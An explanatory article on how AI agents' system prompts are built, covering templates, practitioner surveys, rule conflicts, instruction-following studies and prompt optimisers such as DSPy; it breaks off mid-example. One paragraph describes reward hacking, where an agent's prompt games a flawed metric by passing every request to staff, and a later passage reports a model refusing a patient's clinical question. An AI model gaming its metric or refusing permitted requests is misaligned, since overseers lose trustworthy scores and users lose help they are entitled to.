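# How the system prompts of AI agents are built: hand-written templates, automated optimisation and instructions written by models

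## What a system prompt is and how people build one today

A system prompt is the text that a language model receives before any message from a user. It sets out the model's job, the rules it should follow and the form its answers should take, and it changes little from one conversation to the next. Most companies that build products on language models do not train their own. They use a model that many other companies also use, and rely heavily on the system prompt to adapt it to their product.

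Companies rarely publish their system prompts, so outsiders know them largely through leaks. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) merged four community collections of leaked and reconstructed prompts into a set of 407 from 62 vendors. Most of the text is operational specification, like the contents of a staff manual. Far less of it concerns values or what to refuse. A matched comparison with prompts that vendors had published themselves showed the same pattern.

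The system prompt matters most in an agent, which is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model can ask for a tool, such as a database search. The program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then acts again. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers build these systems, similarly defines agents as combining a model's decisions, tool use and feedback from the environment. An ordinary chatbot's prompt shapes answers that a person then reads, but an agent's prompt also governs actions, some of which, such as payments, are hard to undo.

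### What the model receives in one call

Take an invented agent that handles returns for a shop selling bicycle parts. Its system prompt begins like this:

> You handle return requests for a shop that sells bicycle parts. Look up the order before you answer. Approve the return if the customer asks within 30 days. Pass any order above €200 to a member of staff.

A customer writes that a pair of brake levers does not fit and asks to send them back. The program that runs the agent makes its first call to the model, sending the system prompt, descriptions of three tools (one finds an order, one approves a return, one passes the case to staff) and the customer's message. The model outputs a request to run the order search. The program runs the search and gets a delivery date and a price.

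The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so for the second call the program sends everything again and adds the search request and its result. The model responds with a request to approve the return. The program then makes a third call, which also includes the outcome of the approval, and the model writes the reply to the customer. The table gives invented but plausible sizes in tokens, the units in which a model reads text. A token is about four characters of English.

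| Part of the input | Where it comes from | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's developers | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Tool descriptions | The shop's developers | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Customer's message | The customer | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Earlier tool requests and results | The model and the shop's software | 0 | 100 | 160 |
| Total | | 630 | 730 | 790 |

The model reads 2,150 tokens over the three calls, and 1,200 of them (56%) are the same system prompt read three times. On a longer task, the fourth row grows with every step, so the system prompt's share falls. Other agents also receive documents retrieved by a search, or the history of a long conversation.

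Real systems show the same repetition. Datadog, a monitoring company, analysed calls that its customers' applications made in March 2026 and estimated in *State of AI Engineering* that system prompts made up 69% of all input tokens. The estimate is based on character counts and covers simple applications as well as agents. It also describes only Datadog's customers, who lean towards cloud software more than companies in general. Datadog counts guidance on tools as part of the system prompt. The boundary is loose in practice, because a tool description such as "use only after finding the order" is also an instruction.

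### Testing a prompt

In the shop's prompt, "within 30 days" could mean 30 days from the order or from delivery, and the agent may read it either way. A developer might add "of delivery", but would need to test whether the new wording helps. People who run such tests have specific terms for them.

A rollout is one complete run of the agent on one task, followed by scoring. For the returns agent, the run goes from the customer's message to the final reply. The trace is the text record of the rollout, including the model's reasoning, the tool calls, their results and any error messages. The metric is the function that scores the agent's output. A simple metric for the returns agent gives 1 if the order ends up in the correct state and 0 otherwise.

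Metrics are easy to get wrong. Suppose the shop's metric penalised the agent only for approving returns it should have declined. A prompt that told the agent to pass every request to staff would get a perfect score but save them no work. Exploiting a flaw in the metric to raise the score, instead of doing the task well, is called reward hacking.

The tasks need to be divided into three sets. Suppose the shop has 300 past requests for which it knows the right outcome. It might use 100 as training examples, from which a person or a program gets ideas for changing the prompt, for instance by reading the traces of failures. It might use another 100 as validation examples, to compare the candidate prompts and choose the best one. The last 100 are test examples, which it doesn't use until it has made that choice.

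The last group is needed because a prompt can score well by luck. Ten prompts might each succeed on 70% of all the requests the shop will ever get. On 100 examples, chance typically moves a score by four or five percentage points, so the best of the ten would score about 77% if their scores vary independently. The shop would believe it had found a seven-point improvement when it had found none. Running that prompt on the test examples would give a score of around 70%.

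### Prompt building as a choice problem

With these terms, building a system prompt becomes a problem of choice:

$$
p^{*}=\arg\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim A(p,x)}\big[\mu(o,x)\big]\qquad\text{using at most } B \text{ rollouts}
$$

Here $p$ is a prompt, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of candidate prompts, and $x$ is a task drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of tasks the agent will face. $A(p,x)$ is the agent working on task $x$ with prompt $p$, $o$ is its output, and $\mu$ is the metric. The goal is to find the candidate prompt with the highest average score, using at most $B$ rollouts. The formula averages twice because tasks differ and because the same agent with the same prompt can handle the same task differently on different runs.

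Nobody can calculate that average exactly, because nobody has all the future tasks. What a developer can do is estimate it from $m$ examples:

$$
\hat{J}(p)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mu(o_i,x_i)
$$

This is the mean of the scores on the examples at hand. For a metric that gives only 0 or 1, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{J(1-J)/m}$, where $J$ is the true success rate. With a budget of 2,000 rollouts and a success rate of 70%, the shop can compare 20 prompts on 100 examples each, with a standard error of about 4.6 points, or 5 prompts on 400 examples each, with a standard error of about 2.3 points. Testing more prompts raises the chance that a good one is among them but makes it harder to identify.

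A developer who edits a prompt by hand works on the same problem without writing it down. The tasks are whichever requests come to mind, the metric is the developer's own judgement, and the budget may be six or seven rollouts. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes ordinary practice similarly, with developers reviewing the agent's runs and then refining the prompts and tool interfaces. A person working this way notices faults that no metric was designed to detect, but has little protection against being misled by luck in a small sample.

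### From hard-coded text to prompts that models write

The simplest method is to type the prompt into the program as a fixed string, as in the shop's example. With a prompt template, a person still writes every sentence, but software fills in slots and adds optional blocks before each call. The shop's template could have a slot for the return period, which differs between countries, and a block of extra rules for trade buyers.

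Many developers now use a model to help edit their system prompts. They give it the draft and a few failed conversations, ask for a revision and keep the parts they like.

A prompt optimiser automates that decision as well. It is a program that starts from a seed prompt, proposes changes, scores them on examples and keeps the better ones. The best-known library for this is DSPy. In *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*, engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox describe how they first calibrated judge models against a small set of human-labelled examples. They then used the judges' scores to optimise the system prompt of the chat agent in Dash, a Dropbox product, and they report far fewer incomplete answers and lower token use. People still had a large influence on the result, through the labels and the metric they set before the search began.

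In the most automated case, a model writes the whole prompt, for another model or for itself. The returns agent might start a second agent to inspect photographs of damaged parts, and write the second agent's instructions at that moment. The prompt can then take effect without anyone seeing it first.

### How common each method is

The best figures come from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. The study concentrates on 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot phase. Of these respondents, 53 gave a usable answer to a question about how each agent's system prompts are created.

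| How the team builds its system prompts | Share | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, as hard-coded strings or templates | 33.9% | 19 |
| By hand in combination with a model that helps to write or refine | 44.6% | 25 |
| With semi-automatic prompt engineering or optimisation, such as DSPy | 8.9% | 5 |
| From libraries or templates that others have written | 3.6% | 2 |
| Fully autonomously, by agents | 3.6% | 2 |

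Pan and colleagues published the percentages without the counts. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of systems only if the total is 56. On that basis, the counts in the table add up to 53, and the other three respondents probably ticked "I don't know". According to a caption in the paper, respondents could choose more than one answer, but the questionnaire lists the question as single-answer, and the sums are consistent with the questionnaire.

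The categories are broader than their short names suggest. The first row includes both templates and fixed strings, so the survey doesn't distinguish between them. Pan and colleagues add the first two rows to get their figure of 79% of teams relying on manual construction, but in the larger of those rows a model also contributes to the text.

The 9% figure for optimisers needs the most care because it represents only five of the 56 systems. Even in a random sample, that count would be compatible with a true share of about 4% to 19%. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) also uses the figure more broadly than the survey does, as the share of systems with any automated design, "including simple LLM-assisted prompt tuning". The survey counts that kind of help in the 45%.

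The interviews gave a similar result to the survey, with one team in 20 having explored automated optimisation. Optimisers and fully autonomous prompt writing were somewhat more common among all 85 respondents who answered the survey question, a group that included those with prototypes and research systems. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that developers mostly use automation for experiments.

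Prompt lengths vary widely. Of 33 deployed agents, 52% had prompts under 500 tokens, less than a page of text. Another 24% used 500 to 2,500 tokens, and 12% used 2,500 to 10,000. The remaining 12%, four agents, exceeded 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article. Respondents estimated the length of a typical prompt themselves and could answer in words or tokens. According to the interviews, long prompts usually grow gradually as teams add guardrails, exceptions, policies and domain knowledge.

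Pan and colleagues believe that many teams still write prompts by hand because they want methods they can control and interpret, and that let them change and debug a prompt quickly. An optimiser requires extra engineering, and its results can look like a black box. They call this speculation from their conversations, as the survey did not ask for reasons. Teams also reported that prompts can stop working well when the underlying model changes.

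Another obstacle is that an optimiser needs a metric it can apply hundreds or thousands of times without human involvement, and many teams have none. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of deployed agents depend mainly on evaluation with a human in the loop, and that three quarters of teams don't use formal benchmarks. Newer surveys have similar findings. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, reported in *State of Agent Engineering* that 52% of professionals run systematic evaluations. Yaron (2026), in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, reported that 61% of respondents judge outputs by manual review and only 27% keep a fixed set of test examples.

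Nie and colleagues blame the difficulty of setting up the search. They argue that software for it is plentiful and well known, but that an engineer has to decide what the optimiser starts from, how much of each trace it receives and how many examples it processes at once. In their experiments, the best settings differed from task to task. This shows that the setup is hard, but not that the teams in the survey tried it and gave up. Only one of 20 interviewed teams had explored optimisation at all, so most had probably never attempted the setup.

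All these figures come from people Pan and colleagues recruited through events and an online course at Berkeley, a developers' meetup and their own professional networks. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and the data are more than a year old. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

No newer survey includes the same question. The closest is the one behind Yaron's talk, for which Notion, the investment firm Amplify Partners and the software company Vercel collected 1,053 responses in May and June 2026. Its published results do not cover who or what writes the prompts. Of those who answered, 80% adapt a model's behaviour by prompting and 26% by fine-tuning (training the model further on their own examples). Yaron adds that 61% have built or are building their own software to manage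 prompts. The sample leans towards small firms, with about 68% of respondents in organisations of fewer than 100 people. In the 2025 edition, according to its presenter's talk at the AI Engineer conference, 70% of respondents updated their prompts at least once a month, one in ten did so daily, and 31% had no system for managing them.

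## Hand-written prompts and the templates that assemble them

The shop's four-sentence prompt needs no structure. Prompts that run to several pages tend to have much the same parts, though their writers rarely label the parts and few prompts have all of them.

### The parts of an agent prompt

Coding agents, which read, edit and run code in a programmer's project, are the best place to see real prompts, because some are open source and people have extracted the prompts of others. The last column of the table draws on two sources. *PEEK* (2026), a paper on agents with long inputs, reprints the prompt of OpenAI's Codex CLI, and *Weird system prompt artefacts* (2026), from the software company nilenso, collects odd rules. The sentences for the shop are fictional.

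| Part | In the returns agent | In a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Role | You handle return requests for a shop that sells bicycle parts. | "You are a coding agent running in the Codex CLI" |
| Goal | Settle each request in one conversation if the rules allow it. | Mostly left to the user, who brings a new task each time |
| Procedure | Look up the order before you answer. | Cursor: read a file again before patching it, unless you opened it within the last five messages |
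| Tool rules | Use the approval tool once per order. | Codex CLI: "Use the apply_patch tool to edit files" |
| Prohibitions | Never promise a date for the refund. | Gemini CLI: "NEVER talk to the user or describe your changes through comments." |
| Output format | Reply in under 100 words. | Cursor: second- and third-level headings, never first-level ones |
| Examples | A sample request with the correct reply | Sample tool calls, once standard advice for Claude models |

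Coding agents' prompts set a general goal, which is roughly to keep working until the task is finished. In *Arbiter*, an analysis of the Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI prompts, Mason (2026) found instructions to this effect in all three. All three also contain instructions to ask first when a task is ambiguous, so the model has to decide when to ask and when to continue.

Examples, which researchers call demonstrations, can outweigh the rules around them. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) describes an experiment by Carolina Camassa and Derek Shiller with 13 models. They instructed each model to translate every question into Russian, then added earlier turns in which the assistant had answered in French. After a few such turns, the small model Gemma 3 12B followed the instruction less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 kept following it for many more turns but also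 had lapses. The examples were in the conversation rather than the system prompt, so the result is only weak evidence about outdated examples left in a system prompt.

Anthropic has changed its advice on examples. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), it reports that sample tool calls confine its newest models to a narrow range of approaches, and it recommends clearer tools instead. For example, a to-do tool whose status field accepts only "pending", "in_progress" and "completed" shows the model how to use it without a sample call.

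### Six coding agents compared

*How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior* (Breunig, 2026), written with Srihari Sriraman of nilenso, compares prompts extracted from Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cursor, OpenHands and Kimi CLI. The six agents do the same basic job, but the prompts for Claude Code and OpenHands are less than half as long as those for Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. These four prompts give roughly the same priority to the same kinds of instruction. Personality and steering take up over a third of the tokens in Cursor's prompt for GPT-5. Kimi CLI's prompt is by far the shortest and has no guidance on workflow.

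Mason's measurements, also from February 2026, seem to show the opposite: 78,000 characters (about 19,500 tokens) for Claude Code, 27,000 for Gemini CLI and 22,000 for Codex CLI. The likely reason is that the boundary between a system prompt and tool descriptions is loose, and Mason's copy of the Claude Code prompt includes definitions of more than 15 tools. For an earlier version, *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) counted 169 lines of system prompt and 851 lines of tool text.

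Breunig and Sriraman say the prompts differ because each model has its own habits that developers want to correct, and because each product is designed to offer a different experience. Some corrections appear in almost every prompt. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI all restrict comments in code, and several prompts urge the model to make tool calls in parallel. Breunig and Sriraman suspect these corrections are needed because training data contain many chatty comments and mostly one-at-a-time tool calls. Other instructions vary between products. As nilenso notes, the Codex CLI prompt forbids adding tests to a codebase that has none, while Gemini CLI's requires tests with new features and bug fixes.

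To see what the prompt contributes, Breunig and Sriraman ran Claude Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code on problems from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, once with Claude Code's own prompt and once with Codex CLI's. Over many problems, the agent with the Codex prompt read the documentation first and implemented its solution once, while the agent with the original prompt tried something, saw what broke and fixed it.

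Every combination of prompt and model solved the problems in Breunig and Sriraman's subset. Their test is good evidence that a prompt changes how an agent works, but it can't show a difference in success rates. Testing their broader claim, that the prompt determines whether a model reaches its potential, would require harder problems on which some combinations fail.

### How software assembles a prompt

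Templates range from a few lines to a small program. A simple one comes from AgentEnsemble, a framework for building teams of agents. AgentEnsemble's *Prompt Templates* specifies exactly how the software builds the system prompt from four values that a developer supplies. Two of them, the background and the response format, are optional. Here is the template with values for the returns agent:

| Step | What the software adds | Result |
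|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You are", the role and a full stop | You are Returns clerk. |
| 2 | The background, if there is one | You work for a shop that sells bicycle parts. |
| 3 | "Your personal goal is:" and the goal | Your personal goal is: Settle return requests within the shop's rules. |
| 4 | A fixed paragraph, the same for every agent | Three sentences asking for an answer that meets the task's requirements, is accurate and has no needless preamble |
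| 5 | "Output format instructions:" and the format, if there is one | Output format instructions: Reply in under 100 words. |

The template leaves out the article in "You are Returns clerk", as it does in AgentEnsemble's own example, which begins "You are Senior Research Analyst." The omission is probably harmless, but a developer who fills in the role never sees the finished sentence. The task goes into a separate user message, after any results from earlier tasks, so that the model reads the background first.

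Claude Code has a far more elaborate template. The tool's source code leaked by accident in spring 2026, and Breunig's *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (2026) lists the template's 28 pieces of text in order. Eight always appear, sometimes in different versions, and the other 20 appear only under certain conditions.

The software starts with base text on the agent's role, its permissions, coding style and caution before irreversible actions. It then adds a marker, which never reaches the model, to separate text that stays the same across sessions from text specific to one session. Model providers can reuse their processing of an opening passage they have already handled, so putting the stable text first reduces repeated computation.

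Most of the conditional blocks come after the marker. For example, if the agent can start sub-agents, the software adds guidance on when to use them. It also fills slots with the working directory, the operating system and the model's name, and adds any language or custom style the user has chosen. Any text the user has asked to append comes last.

Some conditions depend on who the user is. The prompt for Anthropic's employees included a limit of 25 words between tool calls and a different section on how to communicate, so their everyday experience was an imperfect test of the prompt customers used.

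Programmers put a project's own instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code includes with the user's content and not in the system prompt. According to *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (2025), the agent reads this file for every request, and the file typically contains style rules, a map of the directories, and build and test commands. People write many of these files, and models write others.

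When a prompt has many authors, the software partly determines whose instructions take precedence. In the Agent Patterns framework, for example, a developer's override replaces the default prompt, and custom instructions are then added to the end of whichever prompt is in use, according to the framework's *Prompt Overrides Deep Dive*. These rules determine exactly which text the model receives, but not which instruction it follows when two conflict.

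If two passages in that text conflict, the outcome depends on the model. Mason found that all three coding prompts name several sources of authority, such as configuration files and user messages, without fully specifying which takes priority. Model developers have tried to train models to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above tools. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites research in which models did not reliably follow such rankings and responded more to signs of authority or expertise in the text. Position can also matter. Anthropic reports that its earlier models were sometimes more likely to follow instructions near the end of the input.

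### Counting the variants

AgentEnsemble's two optional parts give four possible layouts: with both, with neither, or with either one. Each further optional block doubles the number. If a template has $k$ blocks that can be on or off independently, it can produce

$$
2^{k}\ \text{prompts, so}\quad 2^{12}=4{,}096 .
$$

Suppose the shop's template grew to 12 such blocks, covering cases such as trade buyers, damaged goods and holiday periods. Testing all 4,096 versions on 100 examples each would take 409,600 rollouts, about 200 times the budget of 2,000 in the earlier example, so the shop would have to release versions it had never run.

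Pairwise testing, a method from software testing, is a partial remedy. Seven well-chosen prompts are enough to cover all four on-and-off combinations of every pair of the 12 blocks. At 100 examples per prompt, this takes 700 rollouts. Pairwise testing catches a clash between the trade-buyer block and the holiday block, but it can miss a fault that appears only when three particular blocks are present.

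Several of Claude Code's 20 conditional pieces concern sub-agents and disappear together when that feature is off, so the pieces allow fewer combinations than the million or so they would give if they were independent. Many pieces also have more than one wording, which raises the number of possible prompts. A single user may see very few of them. Mason captured 49 Claude Code sessions in one week of March 2026 and found that, within a version of the product, only the section with the working directory, date and similar details varied. Those sessions may have shared most of their settings, so they are weak evidence of how much the prompt varies across all users.

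### Text that a framework adds

A developer who builds on a framework may be sending instructions that someone else wrote. For example, the development kit for Snowflake's coding agent inserts a built-in system prompt for editing files, searching code and running commands. The developer can add to this prompt or replace it.

Replacing a default prompt can remove safeguards the developer did not know about. The Agent Patterns framework has default prompts of 150 to more than 300 lines, each in nine sections. If a developer overrides one with "You are a concise writer.", that sentence replaces the whole default. The framework's documentation recommends rebuilding all nine sections in a production override.

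Frameworks can also be built on other frameworks. AgentEnsemble is built on LangChain4j, which adds its own tool instructions when tools are present. AgentEnsemble leaves such instructions out of its template to avoid duplicating or contradicting LangChain4j's. The template therefore doesn't contain everything the model receives.

These additions are hard to notice because the full prompt isn't in any file the developer edits. The developer's code contains a role and a goal, the default is inside an installed package, and the software joins them when it calls the model. Logging the complete request shows what the model received.

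### Compiling prompts from modules

Simerus Mahesh, an engineer at Google, argued in *Building scalable AI agents with modular prompt transpilation* (July 2026) that teams should assemble prompts earlier, before deployment, by building them from source files as they do with programs. One file might hold safety rules and another the instructions for tools. A top-level template includes these files and contains slots and conditions. A program then turns the template into the finished prompt.

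In the example, an agent investigates faults in online services, and its template has a slot for the environment and a condition called `allow_remediation`. If the environment is set to "production" and the condition is true, the finished prompt describes an agent that works in production and may recommend repairs but needs human approval for destructive ones. If the condition is false, the agent may only inspect, summarise and explain. Reviewers can read the finished text and compare it with the previous version.

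During the build, the program checks three things:

- whether every file that the template includes exists
- whether every slot has a value
- whether any files include each other in a circle

Another automated check rebuilds the prompt from its sources and fails the build if the result differs from the stored copy. A typo in a rarely used block then shows up before release instead of during a customer's request.

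A prompt with one module requiring a tool and another forbidding it would pass all of these checks, because none of them covers meaning. Under the proposal, the agent would also fetch specialised modules while it works. That saves tokens, but the compiled prompt no longer contains everything the agent may read. Mahesh offers the design as engineering advice and gives no measurements of its effect on agents.

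### How rules pile up and conflict

Many rules begin as a response to a mistake. Breunig illustrates this with a made-up support prompt, which the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly describes in an account of their conversation. The first version has the model sort tickets into categories such as billing and refunds. A few weeks later, the prompt includes the rule "REFUND REQUESTS ARE NOT BILLING", a second wording of that rule, and a plea not to make this common mistake.

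Real prompts contain similar layers. The Codex CLI prompt names the `apply_patch` tool and then forbids two misspellings of it. It also has a rule against telling users to save a file that the agent has already saved, which nilenso guesses was added because the model had learned to act as a chatbot whose users copy code by hand. Prompts rarely include the reason for a rule, so old rules are risky to delete.

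Breunig (2026), in *The Problem is Prompt Debt*, compares the build-up of instructions in prompts to technical debt, the extra work that quick fixes in software create later. One symptom is repeated rules. The Claude Code prompt had seven instructions to return several tool calls in one response, and a leaked prompt for Claude Fable 5 restated one copyright rule six times. Each repetition makes the effect of the next edit harder to predict. Breunig recommends defining the desired behaviour with tests and letting software search for the wording. Anyone can count the repetitions, but Breunig helps maintain DSPy, which works this way, and so has an interest in the argument.

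Some rules become unnecessary when a new model arrives. Claude Code's prompt shrank from 188 to 169 lines when version 2.0 came out with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* attributes part of the cut to removing quick fixes that Anthropic seems to have trained into the model.

In July 2026, Anthropic made a much larger cut, removing over 80% of the prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. It reports no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic replaced a set of strict limits on code comments with a request to "write code that reads like the surrounding code". The old rules had prevented bad comments from earlier models, but they were wrong for users who wanted thorough documentation.

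Anthropic moved some of the instructions it cut elsewhere. Guidance on code review, for example, became a module that the agent loads when needed. Coding evaluations may also miss the value of some rules, such as one about asking before deleting files, so the 80% figure does not show that four fifths of the instructions were useless. Still, the cut is strong evidence that a long prompt can contain instructions that are no longer needed, and that a team without evaluations would have trouble finding this out.

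Piled-up rules can also contradict each other. Mason divided Claude Code's February 2026 prompt into 56 blocks and labelled 21 problems by hand. Four were direct contradictions involving TodoWrite, a tool for keeping a task list. General instructions required the agent to "ALWAYS use" it, while the instructions for saving changes to a project's history included "NEVER use TodoWrite". Another 13 were overlaps, where the same rule appeared in two or three places with slightly different wording.

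Gemini CLI assembles its prompt from modules, and Mason describes problems with how they work together. One module requires a sentence of explanation before every tool call, and another limits output to fewer than three lines. An agent that needs several tools can't obey both. Mason also notes that users could save preferences during a session, but the instructions for summarising a long session had no field for them, so a summary would lose them.

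It is less clear how much harm such conflicts cause, because Mason examined the text and did not run the agents. A human reader would probably treat the narrow TodoWrite ban as an exception to the general rule, and a model may do the same. Anthropic found conflicting instructions about comments and documentation in records of its own staff's sessions. It reports that Claude generally works out what the user wants but has to reason more to do so. This suggests that such conflicts usually add computation and occasionally lead to a wrong choice.

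Mason estimates that a program could have detected 20 of the 21 problems from the text alone, by checking which blocks cover the same subject and whether one requires what the other forbids. Such a check would fill the gap in Google's build process. The estimate rests on one person's labels for one prompt. Mason also had several models read all three prompts freely, which produced 152 further findings. He kept no record of checking each one, so their accuracy is unknown.

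### Small changes of wording

A single sentence can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's November 2026 guide to Claude Fable 5.2, which reports a test of a sentence telling the model it is the owner and long-term maintainer of the code. On small coding tasks, the model merged duplicated code into one shared function in under 10% of runs without the sentence and in about 75% with it. The sentence does not mention duplication, and a developer who added it for another reason would also get this effect, whether or not they wanted it.

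In a 2026 study that Breunig cites, researchers asked Claude Opus a clinical question in a patient's voice, and it declined all ten times. When they presented the same facts in a physician's voice, it answered all ten times. The change of voice also changes who seems to be asking, which a model can reasonably consider. In both this study and Anthropic's test, the meaning changed along with the phrasing.

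Earlier work found that even an irrelevant detail could affect behaviour. In 2024 Victoria Li, Yida Chen and Naomi Saphra showed that naming a favourite American football team changed how often a model refused sensitive requests. The models they tested are now old, so the finding is best treated as historical. The newer results suggest that developers still need to test an edit on all of the agent's work, including behaviour that the edit doesn't mention.

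Changing the format of a long list of rules seems to have limited benefit. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models the same rules in four formats. By the time the list reached 80 rules, no model followed all of them in any format.

### Compliance as the number of instructions grows

The same experiment measured how quickly compliance drops as the list of rules grows. The models had to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as ending with an exact sentence or avoiding a certain word. A program checked whether they followed each rule. The experiment ran 20 trials for each combination of model, format, number of rules and placement (system prompt or user message), for a total of 4,800.

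Following every rule is a strict standard. If a model follows each rule with probability $q$, independently of the others, it follows all $N$ with probability $q^{N}$. At $q=0.95$ and $N=80$, that is about 1.7%. A model could therefore follow nearly every rule nearly every time and still have a perfect-response rate of zero.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) measured the share of individual instructions that models followed, which avoids this problem. If instructions did not interfere with one another, the share would stay the same as the list grew. On requests for advice, it fell steeply:

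| Instructions at once | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 5 | 83% | 82% | 85% |
| 16 | 62% | 54% | 26% |
| 20 | 60% | 43% | 20% |

The three models perform almost identically up to five instructions and then diverge, so a developer who tried only a short prompt would not see the difference. Performance also depends on which instructions are combined. For Sonnet, a requirement to answer in JSON, a rigid data format, was the main source of conflict with other instructions. These three models are no longer the strongest available, and the newest ones may do better.

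On coding tasks, compliance declines with even fewer instructions. In *SWE-IF* (2025), most advanced models scored below 50 out of 100 on following every instruction once there were three or more. Models followed the first instruction best when they wrote the code in one go, and the last one best when they revised code over several turns.

Every rule in these experiments applied to every answer, but many rules in a real agent prompt apply only to some tasks, like the shop's rule about orders above €200. A prompt with 80 rules may have only ten or so that apply to a given task. The results therefore probably overstate the problems with long prompts whose rules rarely apply together.

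AgentIF, the test closest to practice, pairs system prompts from real agent applications with user requests. According to the review in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), even the best model tested fully satisfied fewer than 30% of these instructions. Models struggled most with tool descriptions and complicated structures of constraints. The review also describes RECAST, a project that improved models' ability to follow complex instructions by fine-tuning them on large numbers of constraints extracted from real prompts.

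## Optimisers that search by score

The kind of automated search that Breunig recommends can work with very little information. The simplest optimisers use only a score for each prompt to decide which prompts to keep and what to try next.

Early researchers guided the search with gradients, which show how a change in the prompt would affect the output. Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, which developers who rent a model over the internet don't have. Later methods need only text and scores.

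### Four early methods

APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), which Yongchao Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives a model several inputs with their correct outputs and prompts it for an instruction that could have produced those outputs. It collects many candidate instructions, scores each one on a sample of examples and keeps the best. In an optional further round, the model rewords the best ones and APE scores the new versions. For the returns agent, APE would give the model past requests with the staff's decisions, and the model would generate instructions that might match the shop's policy.

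In APE, the model that writes the candidates never sees their scores. OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), from Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2023, puts the scores into the meta-prompt, which is the text that instructs the model to write a better prompt. After three rounds on the shop's validation examples, the invented history might look like this:

| Instruction tried | Score |
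|---|---|
| Approve returns within 30 days. | 61 |
| Check the date before you approve a return. | 64 |
| Approve a return if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery. | 72 |

The model has to write an instruction that would score higher. It might build on the word "delivery" and propose "Look up the delivery date and approve the return if it was no more than 30 days ago." OPRO scores the proposal, adds it to the history and repeats. The model can also follow a difference that is due to chance, because with 100 examples the gap between scores of 61 and 64 is smaller than the standard error. The best-known instruction OPRO has found, in tests on maths problems, is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."

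EvoPrompt (Qingyan Guo and colleagues, 2023) maintains a population of prompts and works in four steps:

1. Pick two prompts, favouring those with high scores.
2. Ask a model to combine them (crossover).
3. Ask the model to alter the result (mutation).
4. Score the new prompt, and drop the weakest prompts so that the population stays the same size.

If one parent prompt has a good rule about dates and the other has a good rule about expensive orders, their offspring can have both. PromptBreeder (Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues, 2023) also evolves the instructions for changing prompts. It pairs each prompt with a mutation instruction, such as "make this more specific". It compares two prompts at a time and replaces the lower-scoring one with an altered copy of the other. Sometimes a model rewrites the mutation instruction too, so useful mutation instructions can spread through the population.

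All four methods mainly tune a single prompt that has its own score. But an agent may use several prompts, and its developer often has a score only for the final result. If a program writes a search query, reads the results and drafts an answer, the developer can't tell from a score of 0 which of the three prompts caused the failure. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) calls this the credit assignment problem.

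### How DSPy turns a program into prompts

DSPy (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) starts from a whole program. The developer describes each step, and the software writes most of the prompt text. The paper compares writing prompts by hand to setting a classifier's weights by hand, which people no longer do.

DSPy calls the description of a step a signature. It lists the input and output fields, with an optional instruction. The signature `english_document -> french_translation` is enough for a translation prompt, because DSPy builds an instruction from the field names.

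A module is a way to carry out a signature. `Predict` makes one call to the model. `ChainOfThought` adds an output field for reasoning, which the model fills in before it answers. `ReAct` calls tools in a loop, which makes it an agent. Each module has parts that an optimiser can change, mainly the instruction and the demonstrations.

The metric can be a Python function or another DSPy program that uses a model to judge the output. The compile step takes the program, the metric and some training examples, and returns a copy of the program with new prompts.

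This small program decides on returns for the bicycle shop. The developer has already chosen a model, and `past_requests` holds the shop's training examples.

```python
import dspy

rules = ("Answer approve, decline or staff. Approve a return within "
         "30 days. Pass any order above €200 to staff.")

decide = dspy.ChainOfThought(dspy.Signature(
    "request, days_since_order, days_since_delivery, price -> decision",
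    rules))

def correct(example, prediction, trace=None):
    return prediction.decision == example.decision

optimizer = dspy.BootstrapFewShot(
    metric=correct, max_bootstrapped_demos=2, max_labeled_demos=2)
compiled = optimizer.compile(decide, trainset=past_requests)
```

The next table gives an invented result, without the formatting that DSPy adds around each field.

| Part of the prompt | Before compilation | After compilation |
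|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The three sentences in `rules` | The same three sentences |
| First demonstration | None | Request: the pedals don't fit. Days since order: 36. Days since delivery: 28. Price: €45. Reasoning: the pedals arrived 28 days ago, so the return is in time. Decision: approve |
| Second demonstration | None | Request: I bought the wrong wheels. Days since order: 9. Days since delivery: 4. Price: €310. Reasoning: the order is above €200. Decision: staff |
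| New case | The customer's request, the two day counts and the price | The same |

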